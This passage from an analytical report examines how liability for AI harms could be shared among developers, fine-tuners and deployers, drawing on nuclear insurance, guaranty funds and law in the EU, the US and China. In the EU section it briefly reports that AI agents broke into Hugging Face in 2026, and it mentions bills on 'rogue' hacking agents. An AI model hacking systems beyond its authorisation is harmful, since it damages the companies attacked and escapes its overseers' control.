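In the three-firm example, where the firms split liability equally, each spent $11.1m on safety when they decided separately and $100m when they decided together. Firms often cannot write a binding contract to spend the larger sum, because no court could check whether each had done the work it promised. They can still cooperate if each expects to lose more later than it gains by cheating now.

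### What cheating costs

Suppose the developer, fine-tuner and deployer each promise to spend $100m a year on safety. Each then bears $200m a year, made up of its own spending and a third of the remaining $300m in harm. If the fine-tuner secretly cuts its spending to $11.1m, harm rises to $433m, but the fine-tuner's total costs fall to $156m, so it gains $44m a year. Once its partners find out, they cut back too. Each firm then bears $244m a year, so the fine-tuner is $44m a year worse off than if it had kept its promise.

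The yearly gain and the later yearly loss are equal, so the outcome depends on how soon the partners notice and how much the fine-tuner cares about the future. Let *δ* be the value today of a dollar due next year, allowing for interest and for the chance that the firms stop working together. If the partners take *T* years to notice, honesty pays when

*δᵀ* ≥ 1/2

At a 10% interest rate, with no chance of the partnership ending, the firms have about seven years to catch a partner who cheats. A 20% chance each year that the partnership ends shortens this to about two years. AI firms may well switch suppliers faster than that.

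The partners must be able to see safety work directly, because accidents are too infrequent to expose cheating quickly. If the fine-tuner cheats, the average number of accidents rises from 1 to 1.4 a year, and its partners would need roughly 20 years of records to distinguish that increase from bad luck. The partners could punish the cheat by cutting their own safety spending, but this would also hurt patients and themselves. A penalty that falls only on the cheat works better, such as a higher price, loss of access to a model or expulsion from a shared insurance scheme.

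The number of firms sharing liability also matters, because someone has to pay for monitoring. Suppose an audit costs $10m and gets a firm to spend $100m on safety instead of the amount it would choose alone. With three firms sharing harm equally, the audit cuts harm by $133m and saves each firm $44m, so either of the other two firms would gain by paying for it. With 30 firms, the audit cuts harm by $193m but saves each firm only $6.4m, so no firm would pay for it alone, even though the group would come out $83m ahead. A large group therefore needs a common inspector that all its members pay for.

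### Rivals who guarantee one another

Ben Gil Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes applying this kind of pressure to the developers of the most capable models. (He is not the Friedman who described the liability-sharing rule.) If one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses similar formulas to set banks' contributions.

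Under the scheme, the developer that caused the harm would face the same rule as before, whether negligence or strict liability. The other developers would face no-fault collective liability, because they would pay however careful they had been. But if courts rarely hold any developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges, the guarantee will rarely matter.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five developers has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $400bn catastrophe and could pay $100bn of it. A precaution that halved one developer's risk would prevent $200m of expected harm a year. The table shows who would save that money if the four rivals had equal shares.

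| | Ordinary liability | Rivals pay once the developer has nothing left | Rivals pay everything above $50bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer that takes the precaution | $50m | $50m | $25m |
| Each of its four rivals | $0 | $37.5m | $44m |
| Victims left without compensation | $150m | $0 | $0 |

If the precaution costs $120m a year, the developer will not buy it out of self-interest alone under any of these rules. The guarantee in the middle column leaves the developer's own stake unchanged but gives its rivals $150m a year to gain from the precaution. If each rival contributed $20m, the developer would pay only $40m for a precaution that saved it $50m, and everyone would be better off. Compared with ordinary liability, the proposal therefore raises safety effort mainly through rivals' efforts to make one another safer.

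### Friedman's answer on moral hazard

A developer might take more risks if it expected rivals to pay for the consequences. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer can pay no more, as in the middle column. He also considers earlier triggers, because bankruptcy might stop a developer just before a safety breakthrough, or send its staff and technology to a less scrupulous firm. The trigger could be a fixed sum, a percentage of what the developer can pay, or an official's decision.

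An earlier trigger weakens the developer's incentive to take precautions. In the example, a $50bn trigger halves what the developer saves by taking them. Friedman would offset this by treating the rivals' payments as a loan to the developer and by restricting its access to government grants and legal safe harbours. The loan would restore the developer's incentive only if the developer survived and earned enough to repay it.

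He adds that moral hazard already exists, since victims absorb whatever a bankrupt developer cannot pay. His scheme would move that cost to rivals, who would press the developer harder the more reckless they thought it had become. This is a good point, though a limited one. People who might die in an engineered epidemic cannot inspect a developer, while a rival at least knows what to look for.

His other safeguard, the risk-based shares, seems weaker because computing power, model size and revenue measure a developer's scale rather than its care. Doubling its safety team would change none of these measures, while training smaller models would probably reduce all three. In the example, a developer that cut its share of rivals' unpaid damages from 25% to 22.5% would save about $30m a year, so the formula might slow expansion a little. The formula would need a reliable measure of safety work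 to reward care.

The guarantee is also limited to the $500bn that the five developers in the example could together pay. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16tn. A disaster on that scale would leave the whole industry judgment-proof, because $500bn would cover only about 3% of the cost.

### What rivals could do to one another

The most promising effect is that developers might share safety tools. Friedman notes that a developer gains little today from inventing a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in models, because others can copy it and the inventor cannot charge much. Under his scheme, an inventor who gave away a tool that halved the risk at all four rivals would save $150m a year in expected payments, without having to inspect or punish anyone.

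Watching a rival's safety work is much harder. Developers guard their training methods closely, and a developer that asked to see a competitor's unreleased model would have commercial reasons for asking. Developers also could not expel a reckless competitor from the market. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (2025), Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and perhaps to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, that offers more cover to those that take more precautions. Friedman cites large American law firms, many of which insure one another this way although they compete for clients and could buy ordinary cover.

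Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) describes a tension between cooperation that makes AI safer and antitrust law, which exists to protect competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive American courts' "rule of reason", under which judges weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He suggests writing an exemption into the statute to remove doubt. The exemption's scope would matter a great deal. If five developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, the public might be safer, but the developers would also face no new competition from one another during that time.

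Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, doubts that shared liability would be enough to make developers cooperate. Each would still be tempted to cut corners because the others would bear most of the cost. Even developers that cared only about the public would face the unilateralist's curse. If each decides alone whether a model is safe to release, the most optimistic developer's judgment determines whether it is released, and a larger group is more likely to include a developer that is badly mistaken.

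Trout would instead require developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a mutual that they all own. They would pay premiums before any accident and elect the mutual's board, which would give them indirect influence over one another's conduct. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a professional interest in this proposal. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that both a mutual and shared residual liability could have a role, and that shared residual liability would make explicit a liability that developers already share through their reputation.

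### Reactors and their owners

Trout's evidence comes from nuclear power, where American law has made operators guarantee one another since 1975. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each reactor site carries $500m of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator owes up to about $158m for each of its reactors. The 95 reactors in the pool provide about $15bn in total, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025). (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator.)

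The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that operators pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident, and that the law divides them equally among large reactors. If an accident caused $5bn of damage, insurance would pay the first $500m, and the owner of each reactor, including the one that failed, would owe $47m. Under this part of the scheme, an operator with one reactor would therefore bear about 1% of the damage from its own accident.

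Operators did not set up an effective system for policing one another until after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. To Trout, this suggests that a bill due only after a disaster does not prompt firms to organise. Four years is a short test, but the accident's cost also supports this view. Insurers eventually paid about $71m in claims and legal costs, well within the $140m of private cover then available, so operators did not have to pay for one another's losses. They still founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of 1979.

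Nuclear utilities monitored one another because they were afraid of losing the whole industry. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote the head of one utility telling the others that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Because electricity can come from other sources, the public could respond to another accident by closing every reactor. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, where each firm knows that the economy cannot do without the industry. Nuclear power is therefore good evidence that firms monitor one another when one firm's accident could close them all, but weak evidence that shared liability has the same effect.

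### How INPO makes operators listen

INPO's 22 members include every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States. INPO has a budget of about $110m and 375 staff, and it expected to borrow another 650 people from the industry for short visits in 2025. These figures come from INPO's account of itself in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

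Teams that include staff from other operators inspect each nuclear plant, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives it a score. At a yearly meeting, INPO's president has shown the chief executives how every company ranks. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment". If an operator ignores INPO's advice, INPO can go to the operator's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend the operator's membership.

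Suspension could threaten the operator's business. The NRC requires at least $1.06bn of property insurance at each site, and the only company that sells it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the operators. Trout reports that it insures only INPO members, and INPO's evaluations affect what they pay. AI developers have no comparable way to exclude a reckless rival, but a law that required catastrophe insurance from a single mutual could create one.

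The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how slowly peer pressure can work. INPO criticised its management, found serious problems again a year later, and then sent its president to confront the owner's executives. Another inspection still found many problems. The owner's board pushed its top managers into early retirement only after INPO assembled a panel from across the industry. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted, and safety improved. Trout writes that INPO once got a plant owner's two top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC. This may be the same case, and the leak suggests that peer pressure worked partly because a regulator backed it.

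INPO originally circulated its detailed inspection reports throughout the nuclear industry, but the wording became so diplomatic that the reports lost much of their value. It now sends each report only to the plant's owner and, for most members, to the mutual insurer. AI developers could likewise let a common inspector examine their work without showing it to competitors.

### Did it make reactors safer?

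The United States has had no major reactor accident since Three Mile Island. Taylor and Wolak report that unplanned shutdowns became less frequent, with the largest improvement at the plants that had been having the most. They give INPO much of the credit, but also list other changes. The NRC reformed its own oversight, a research institute developed common safety guidelines, and the number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012. New pricing rules also rewarded plants that ran without interruption. Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

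For decades, regulators also limited what most nuclear operators could charge, so an operator had little to gain from taking risks. An AI developer, by contrast, might win a large market by skipping a month of testing. INPO says that operators have kept sharing safety information even where they now compete to sell electricity. This is mildly encouraging, but those operators are not racing to invent a better reactor.

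A shared reputation can also give firms a reason to keep quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to expose failings at both companies. According to Trout, they settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. AI developers that guaranteed one another's debts would have the same motive and a financial one, because evidence against one could mean that all of them had to pay.

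Established firms may also use a safety body to protect their position. In a critical blog post, Devanney argues that the big utilities control INPO and have little interest in admitting new competitors. In AI, some barriers to entry might be justified, since a new developer with few assets would leave its rivals to pay for most of any catastrophe it caused. But established developers would be poor judges of which barriers were necessary.

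### Insurers that pay for failed insurers

Friedman modelled his proposal on state guaranty funds. When an insurer fails, the fund pays its customers' claims and collects the money from the surviving insurers. Most states set up these funds between 1969 and 1982. Because they did so at different times, researchers could study what insurers did before and after a fund was created.

Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997), in *Guaranty funds and risk-taking*, found that property and liability insurers moved into riskier investments after their states adopted a guaranty fund. According to the 1996 working-paper version, the increase was significant among stock insurers, which shareholders own, but not among mutuals, which their customers own. Mutuals have no outside owners who could profit by taking risks with customers' money. Most large AI developers have outside investors, so they more closely resemble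 stock insurers.

An insurer can also take risks by growing too fast. It receives premiums now and pays claims later, so it can in effect borrow from customers by selling cheap policies. Bohn and Hall (1997), in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, found that more than a third of failed property and casualty insurers had increased their premium income by over 50% in the two years before they failed. Growth was fastest in types of insurance where claims take longest to arrive. Rapid growth may itself have caused some failures, so this does not prove that guaranty funds were responsible. But Bohn and Hall found less of this behaviour where regulators had more resources.

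These findings weaken Friedman's main answer on moral hazard. Guaranty funds also pay only after a company becomes insolvent, yet insurers still took more risks, probably because customers stopped avoiding weak insurers once they no longer had to worry about whether their insurer could pay. That would be less of a problem in AI, because the victims of a catastrophe could not have avoided the developer. Guaranty funds have generally charged insurers by the volume of their business, not by their risk. Bohn and Hall cite research suggesting that risk-based premiums would reduce the bad incentives.

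The surviving insurers had reason to stop their competitors from taking excessive risks, but they evidently did not prevent enough of it. A fund can have hundreds of members, so each pays a small share of any failure, and many states give tax credits that return some of the money. Insurers also have no power to close a competitor. Under Friedman's scheme, each member would pay a larger share because there are only a few leading developers, but the scheme would not by itself give them any power over one another.

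### Borrowers and students

Many lenders in poor countries have made small groups of borrowers guarantee one another's loans. The borrowers usually live near one another, meet every week and want to borrow again, so they meet the conditions for peer monitoring better than almost any group of companies. Giné and Karlan (2014), in *Group versus Individual Liability*, tested whether the guarantee reduces defaults at a bank in the Philippines. They removed it from randomly chosen groups, and three years later those groups had no more defaults than the groups that kept it and had attracted more members. In a second trial, the bank randomly assigned new villages to loans with or without the guarantee. Defaults were no higher without it, though the bank had created fewer groups in those villages.

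The groups kept their weekly meetings in both trials, so borrowers could still see who had paid. This visibility and the hope of another loan may account for most of the effect that lenders had attributed to the guarantee. If AI firms are similar, an open record of safety work could achieve much of what shared liability is meant to achieve. But it is harder to observe whether a firm has trained a model safely than whether a borrower has repaid a small loan.

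In a laboratory experiment reported in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) let groups of four students put money into a common pot. Every unit contributed paid 0.4 units to each member. Without punishment, contributions fell over ten rounds. When students could see what each member had contributed and could pay to fine one another, groups that kept the same members came close to contributing the maximum. The students' most obvious advantage over rival developers was that they could not misreport their contributions to one another.

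### Partners in one supply chain

A developer, a fine-tuner and a hospital already have contracts, and each can refuse to deal with the others, so they are better placed than rival developers to reward and punish one another. But none of them can see everything. The table shows what each can probably see in the case of the clinical assistant.

| Firm | Can usually see | Usually cannot see | Can press its partners by |
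|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own training and tests; customers' queries, if it hosts the model and may keep them | What happened to the patient; how customers use a downloaded copy | Setting terms of use; cutting off access |
| Fine-tuner | How the model performs on its own tests; reports of errors in its product | The developer's training data and unpublished tests; how carefully doctors check the advice | Changing developers; turning away unsafe customers |
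| Hospital | Patients' records; how often doctors reject the advice | How the other two firms trained and tested the assistant | Demanding audits or indemnities (promises to cover its losses); changing suppliers |

Suppose the developer has 5,000 customers like the hospital, each with $45,000 of expected harm a year, and bears a third of that harm. It would not spend $20,000 to inspect one customer, because its share of that customer's harm is only $15,000. But it might buy software that scans every customer's queries for dangerous prescriptions. If the software cost $10m a year, or $2,000 per customer, and cut harm by a fifth, the developer would save $3,000 per customer in liability. If the hospitals alone were liable, it would save nothing unless they paid for the service. In a flat pool of 10,000 firms, it would save less than a dollar per customer. Splitting liability into equal thirds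 can therefore produce more monitoring than either of those rules, but only monitoring that costs little per customer.

Monitoring the developer is harder for hospitals to finance. Suppose a $500,000 independent test of the model would lead the developer to fix faults that cause 5% of the harm at every hospital. A hospital that bore a third of its own harm would save only $750 a year, so it would not commission the test, even though the fixes would prevent more than $11m of harm a year across all 5,000 hospitals. The hospitals would need a body like INPO to test models on their behalf.

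Contracts can also undo shared liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability for developers, says developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms. If the fine-tuner must reimburse the developer for every claim, the developer has no financial reason to monitor the fine-tuner, except to check that it can pay. Banning such clauses would preserve the developer's financial stake, but it would also prevent firms from shifting liability to whichever firm could reduce the harm at the lowest cost.

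Making everyone responsible may weaken the threat of punishment. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, model a manager who cannot see what each member of a team did and is unwilling to punish someone who may be innocent. If the whole team is responsible, the manager cannot tell who should have taken the lead, so nobody expects punishment or makes an effort. If the manager can punish only one named member, that member has a reason to organise the rest. This works only if the others are immune from punishment and will help when asked.

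After a fatal dosing error, a regulator might hesitate to suspend a product or exclude three firms from a market when two of them may have done nothing wrong. A court that divides damages by a fixed formula avoids this problem because it collects each firm's share automatically. Naming one firm in advance would make the regulator's threat more believable, provided that firm could influence its partners. That firm might be the hospital if the product was made for just one, but the fine-tuner is probably a better choice for an assistant sold to thousands.

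## How AI harm is charged to firms today

The developer, the fine-tuner and the hospital already pay something for dosing accidents under current law, and how much depends on the country. A law that made them share the cost of every such accident would replace the current rules. The table shows what the patient who bled after a wrong dose of enoxaparin would face in three places.

| | European Union | United States | China |
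|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the patient can sue | Developer and fine-tuner under product law; hospital under national law | Any of the three, mostly under state law | Any of the three |
| What the patient must prove | A defect that caused the injury; against the hospital, usually carelessness | Carelessness or a defect | Carelessness, in most cases |
| How several liable firms share | Jointly and severally for product claims | Depends on the state | Usually by responsibility; sometimes jointly and severally |
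| Status | New product rules apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | State law in force; federal bills only proposed | Court guidance in force since 7 September 2026 |

### Europe's new product rules

Of the regimes in the table, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive is the closest to no-fault collective liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Private parties normally cannot sue each other under a directive until their state has done this, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older law. Products marketed before that date remain under a 1985 directive that does not mention software.

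The new directive covers software, including AI, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. An injured patient must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Courts can order a firm to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the firm refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

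The fine-tuner is the obvious defendant because it makes the clinical assistant. The developer counts as the maker of a component, and is liable only if the model was defective and made the assistant defective. The developer could argue that a general model is not defective just because it makes errors about kidney patients, since the fine-tuner chose to sell it for prescribing. Whether developers pay under the directive will depend largely on how courts treat that argument.

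A hospital that only uses the assistant is not its manufacturer, so the patient would have to sue the hospital under national law, which usually requires proof of carelessness. If the hospital makes a "substantial modification", for example by retraining the assistant in a way that adds a danger its maker did not foresee, it is liable as a manufacturer unless the injury came from a part it had not changed.

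If the developer and the fine-tuner are both liable, the patient can collect full compensation from either, and national law decides how the two firms divide the cost. The directive lets a manufacturer agree in advance not to reclaim money from a small software supplier, such as a start-up that sold the fine-tuner a dose-checking program. The patient could still sue the start-up, but would have little reason to if the fine-tuner could pay. A start-up with such an agreement might therefore have almost no stake in whether its program works.

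Firms also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may withhold this defence. A firm cannot use it merely because it did not know of the defect, but the defence still weakens developers' incentive to look for dangers that nobody has found yet.

### The directive that Europe dropped

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have kept fault-based liability but made claims easier to prove, through court-ordered disclosure and a presumption that a firm's lapse had caused the AI's output. It would therefore have helped a patient suing the hospital, who gets no help from the product rules.

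The withdrawal still divides the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate on 22 October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability legislation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover the testing and development of AI as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI safety. But parts of that rulebook are not yet in force, and she led Parliament's work on the package that delayed a core part of it, which weakens her argument.

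In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The product directive compensates only individuals, and only for products that a firm has put on the market or into service, so a company attacked by a model still in testing would get nothing from it. Van Sparrentak wants to fill this gap. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members of Parliament think neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large developers run dangerous experiments.

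Uuk adds that since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to fine them. Fines give developers a reason to follow the AI Act, but they don't compensate victims or make developers pay for harm that remains once they comply.

### American tort law and its gaps

An American patient would sue mostly under state law. The patient would usually have to prove that the hospital's staff fell below the professional standard of care, and could sue the developer and the fine-tuner for either carelessness or a defective product. If the defect is in the design, courts in many states ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is close to asking whether it was careless, even though American lawyers describe product liability as strict.

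Whether software counts as a product is still unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed against the chatbot's maker and against Google as the maker of a component. The ruling was an early sign that American courts might hold companies further up an AI supply chain liable. But the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether either was liable or how they should share the damages.

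Since January 2026, a firm in California that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to all three firms in the chain, though each can still argue that it took enough care or that another firm was more to blame.

The Trump administration now presents liability as an alternative to regulation. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. On 9 October 2026, a new federal task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy all the harm, or face unspecified consequences.

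This strategy relies on current cybersecurity and product liability laws, which legal experts doubt are strong enough, according to Eastland. Few precedents define how careful a developer must be. It is also unclear how much responsibility a firm that deploys a model shares for what the model does on the firm's instructions. Given these gaps, a developer might reasonably guess that it will never pay damages.

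### Bills in Congress

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would change who pays. One is a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The liability would be criminal as well as civil, which matters for incentives because firms generally cannot insure against criminal penalties.

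Supporters of the Senate push to hold AI companies liable for rogue hacks said liability would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. That is plausible if companies now pay little or nothing for such attacks.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

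The politics do not follow party lines. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Time is also short, because any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

### China keeps the fault rule

China has no general AI statute, so its Supreme People's Court told judges how to apply existing law in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). Liability requires fault unless a statute provides otherwise. To decide whether a firm was careless, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what precautions the developer and provider took, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

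The law professor Sun Haoliang explains the division in *规则转译* (2026), an article in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报). AI built into physical goods, such as self-driving cars, falls under product liability. Generative AI stays under the fault rule even in medicine, though the provider there owes a higher standard of care. The patient in the dosing case would therefore have to show that someone was careless, and might recover nothing.

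For harm to reputation or privacy, the guidance adds a notice rule. For example, a provider whose chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal becomes liable if it fails to act promptly after that person complains with initial evidence. The provider therefore has a financial reason to fix errors that people report, but much less reason to look for errors before release. A notice rule would be nearly useless for dosing errors, because patients cannot complain about advice they do not know their doctor received.

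However, providers cannot simply wait for complaints. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in People's Court Daily (人民法院报), says the court does not rule out joint and several liability for a provider that ignores obvious wrongdoing by a user. It also mentions two Chinese cases over AI "hallucinations", one that cleared the provider and one that found the provider liable.

Chinese courts may divide damages equally, as in the three-firm example. If a defective driver-assistance system and a careless driver together cause a crash, the victim can sue the driver, the carmaker and the seller. They each pay according to their responsibility, or equally if the court cannot determine their shares, as the legal scholar Shen Weixing told CCTV (央视新闻) in *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026).

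The guidance also addresses firms' control of most of the evidence. If a party withholds electronic data without good reason, the court may accept the other side's claim, according to Legal Daily. After a crash, courts can demand event records from whichever firm controls them (Zhou 周, 2026, *民声｜划清自动驾驶责任红线 为消费者送上“定心丸”*). In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data and methods (Liu 刘, 2026, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*). These rules may raise safety effort without changing the fault standard, because they make careless firms more likely to pay.

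Suppliers of free open-source code get more protection. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), also in People's Court Daily, reports that the guidance's section on intellectual property lets courts excuse suppliers who openly described their code's functions and safety risks. The EU's product directive likewise exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. If another firm fine-tunes such a model, the firms that adapt and deploy it may bear all the liability instead of the original developer.

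### Judgments against a single firm

Courts have so far found it easiest to hold liable the firm whose name the public sees. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. The court rejected the argument that users can check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

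Google develops and deploys the model, so the court did not have to decide which firm in a supply chain was responsible. Google would also pay all of any damages, which gives it a strong reason to improve accuracy. Schneier cites tests that found errors about 10% of the time and estimates that this could mean 16,000 wrong summaries a second. Most are harmless, but at that scale Google might find it cheaper to show fewer summaries than to correct all the wrong ones.

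Air Canada, by contrast, was only a deployer. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made it honour a discount its website's chatbot had wrongly promised, and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The passenger received about C$812. Few people would bring a case over that sum, so an airline may pay for only a small fraction of its chatbot's mistakes.

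Schneier argues that deployers should be liable for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, because otherwise they would gain by replacing people with software. A hospital that paid for its doctors' errors but not for its AI assistant's would have a reason to rely on the assistant even when the doctors were safer. This is a strong argument for making the hospital bear some of the loss, but it does not require the hospital to bear all of it, and it leaves open whether the developer should reimburse part.

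### Contracts and insurance

A firm that loses in court may be able to pass the loss to another firm by contract, but AI vendors' standard terms commonly cap what they owe a business customer at the fees it paid over the previous year. Suppose the fine-tuner pays the developer $60,000 a year, and then pays a patient $900,000 for an error that began in the developer's model. Under such a cap, the fine-tuner could recover at most $60,000 from the developer by contract.

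The cap does not bind the patient, who did not sign the contract and may still be able to sue the developer directly. The EU's directive also bars firms from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person. But firms remain largely free to divide the cost among themselves. If the fine-tuner in the three-firm example agreed to reimburse its partners for every claim, and could afford to, it would bear the whole cost instead of a third. Annual harm would stay at $700m, but harm plus spending would rise from $733m to $800m.

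Vendors sometimes accept more risk than the law requires. Their best-known promises to do so, such as Microsoft's, cover copyright claims, which a large vendor can estimate and control. A promise to compensate injured patients would expose a developer to risk from thousands of hospitals whose practices it cannot see.

Insurance further weakens the link between legal liability and safety. Suppose the deployer must pay for every accident, but its insurer covers 90% of the cost and ignores AI precautions when it sets the premium. The deployer then bears only 10% of the cost, so it spends $1m a year on safety instead of $100m, and harm is $880m instead of $700m.

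American insurers have started to exclude AI from some policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many of them use, has offered optional clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI from general liability cover. A rich hospital group with such an exclusion again bears the full liability itself, but a small firm that fine-tunes models may not have enough money to compensate the victim without insurance.

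### Two baselines

These differences in law, contracts and insurance can reverse the effect of collective liability. Suppose that in the three-firm example only the deployer ever pays, and only for one accident in five, regardless of how careful it was, perhaps because many victims never learn that software was involved. With a stake of 20%, the deployer spends $4m a year on safety and the other two firms spend nothing. If a new law charged each firm a third of the harm from every accident, total safety spending would rise to $33m a year and harm would fall from $860m to $700m.

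If the deployer already pays in full for every accident, then, as in the earlier result, splitting liability into equal thirds cuts total spending from $100m to $33m and leaves harm at $700m. The table also includes an idealised version of Europe's product rules, in which every claim succeeds and the developer and the fine-tuner split the cost.

| Rule | Total safety spending | Harm | Harm plus spending |
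|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer pays for one accident in five | $4m | $860m | $864m |
| Deployer pays for every accident | $100m | $700m | $800m |
| Developer and fine-tuner pay half each | $50m | $700m | $750m |
| Equal thirds | $33m | $700m | $733m |
| Flat pool of 300 firms | about $3,300 | $898m | $898m |

Splitting liability into equal thirds reduces harm if the deployer now pays for less than all accidents, but it raises total safety spending only if the deployer now pays for fewer than about 58% of them. For example, a deployer that now pays for 80% of accidents spends $64m on safety, and harm is $740m. Equal thirds would cut total safety spending to $33m and harm to $700m.

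In this example, harm depends only on the three firms' combined stake, *S*:

harm = $900m − $200m × *S*

Splitting liability into equal thirds therefore reduces harm only if it makes firms pay for more of the harm than they do now, which is not guaranteed. If half the victims never claimed from the new scheme, the firms would together pay for 50% of the harm, total safety spending would be $8m and harm would be $800m. Harm is lower, at $780m, with a deployer that currently pays for 60% of accidents and spends $36m on safety.

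A clear negligence standard would also change the comparison. Suppose a court could see what the deployer spent, excused it if it spent $100m, and otherwise charged it for all the harm in the one case in five that victims could prove. A deployer that spent only $4m would expect to pay $172m in damages, so it would rather spend the $100m, as it would whenever victims could prove more than about 11% of cases. Dividing liability into equal thirds would then cut spending by two thirds without reducing harm, even though victims usually lose under negligence. But courts would first have to settle what care they expect, which American courts have hardly begun to do for AI.

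The flat pool lowers safety spending compared with both deployer baselines. Under the pool, the three firms together pay for only 1% of the harm, so the pool reduces harm only if firms now pay for less than that.

Actual liability may not be far above that level in medicine. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) estimated that only about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals filed a claim. A hospital's stake in AI errors may be higher, because AI systems often keep logs that could make errors easier to prove, and because hospitals also fear the publicity of a lawsuit. But if the deployer's stake were 1.5%, it would spend about $22,500 on safety and harm would be $897m. A flat pool would then make safety only slightly worse, while splitting the cost of every accident into equal thirds would still cut harm to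 $700m.

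## Proposed AI compensation funds and how their levies are set

A compensation fund could reach many injured people whom lawsuits miss. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found that compensation followed in 65 of the AI incidents it studied, or about 6%. AI companies provided it in 53 of those cases, either voluntarily or under legal pressure. Some of the other incidents may not have hurt any identifiable person, and some settlements stay secret, so the share of injured people who receive money could be higher than 6%.

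A fund could also pay sooner. Haykel points out that it needs to confirm only that a harm happened and belongs to a category it covers. It would then pay according to a published scale. The fund could pay the patient who bled after the wrong dose without finding out which of the three firms made the mistake. It would still have to decide whether the dose caused the bleeding, which can be difficult when the patient was already very ill. Firms benefit too, because they can budget for a levy more easily than for a lawsuit.

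These are good reasons to have a fund even if it doesn't improve safety. Its effect on safety depends mainly on how it charges firms, and most of the proposals contain little detail about that.

### Six proposals

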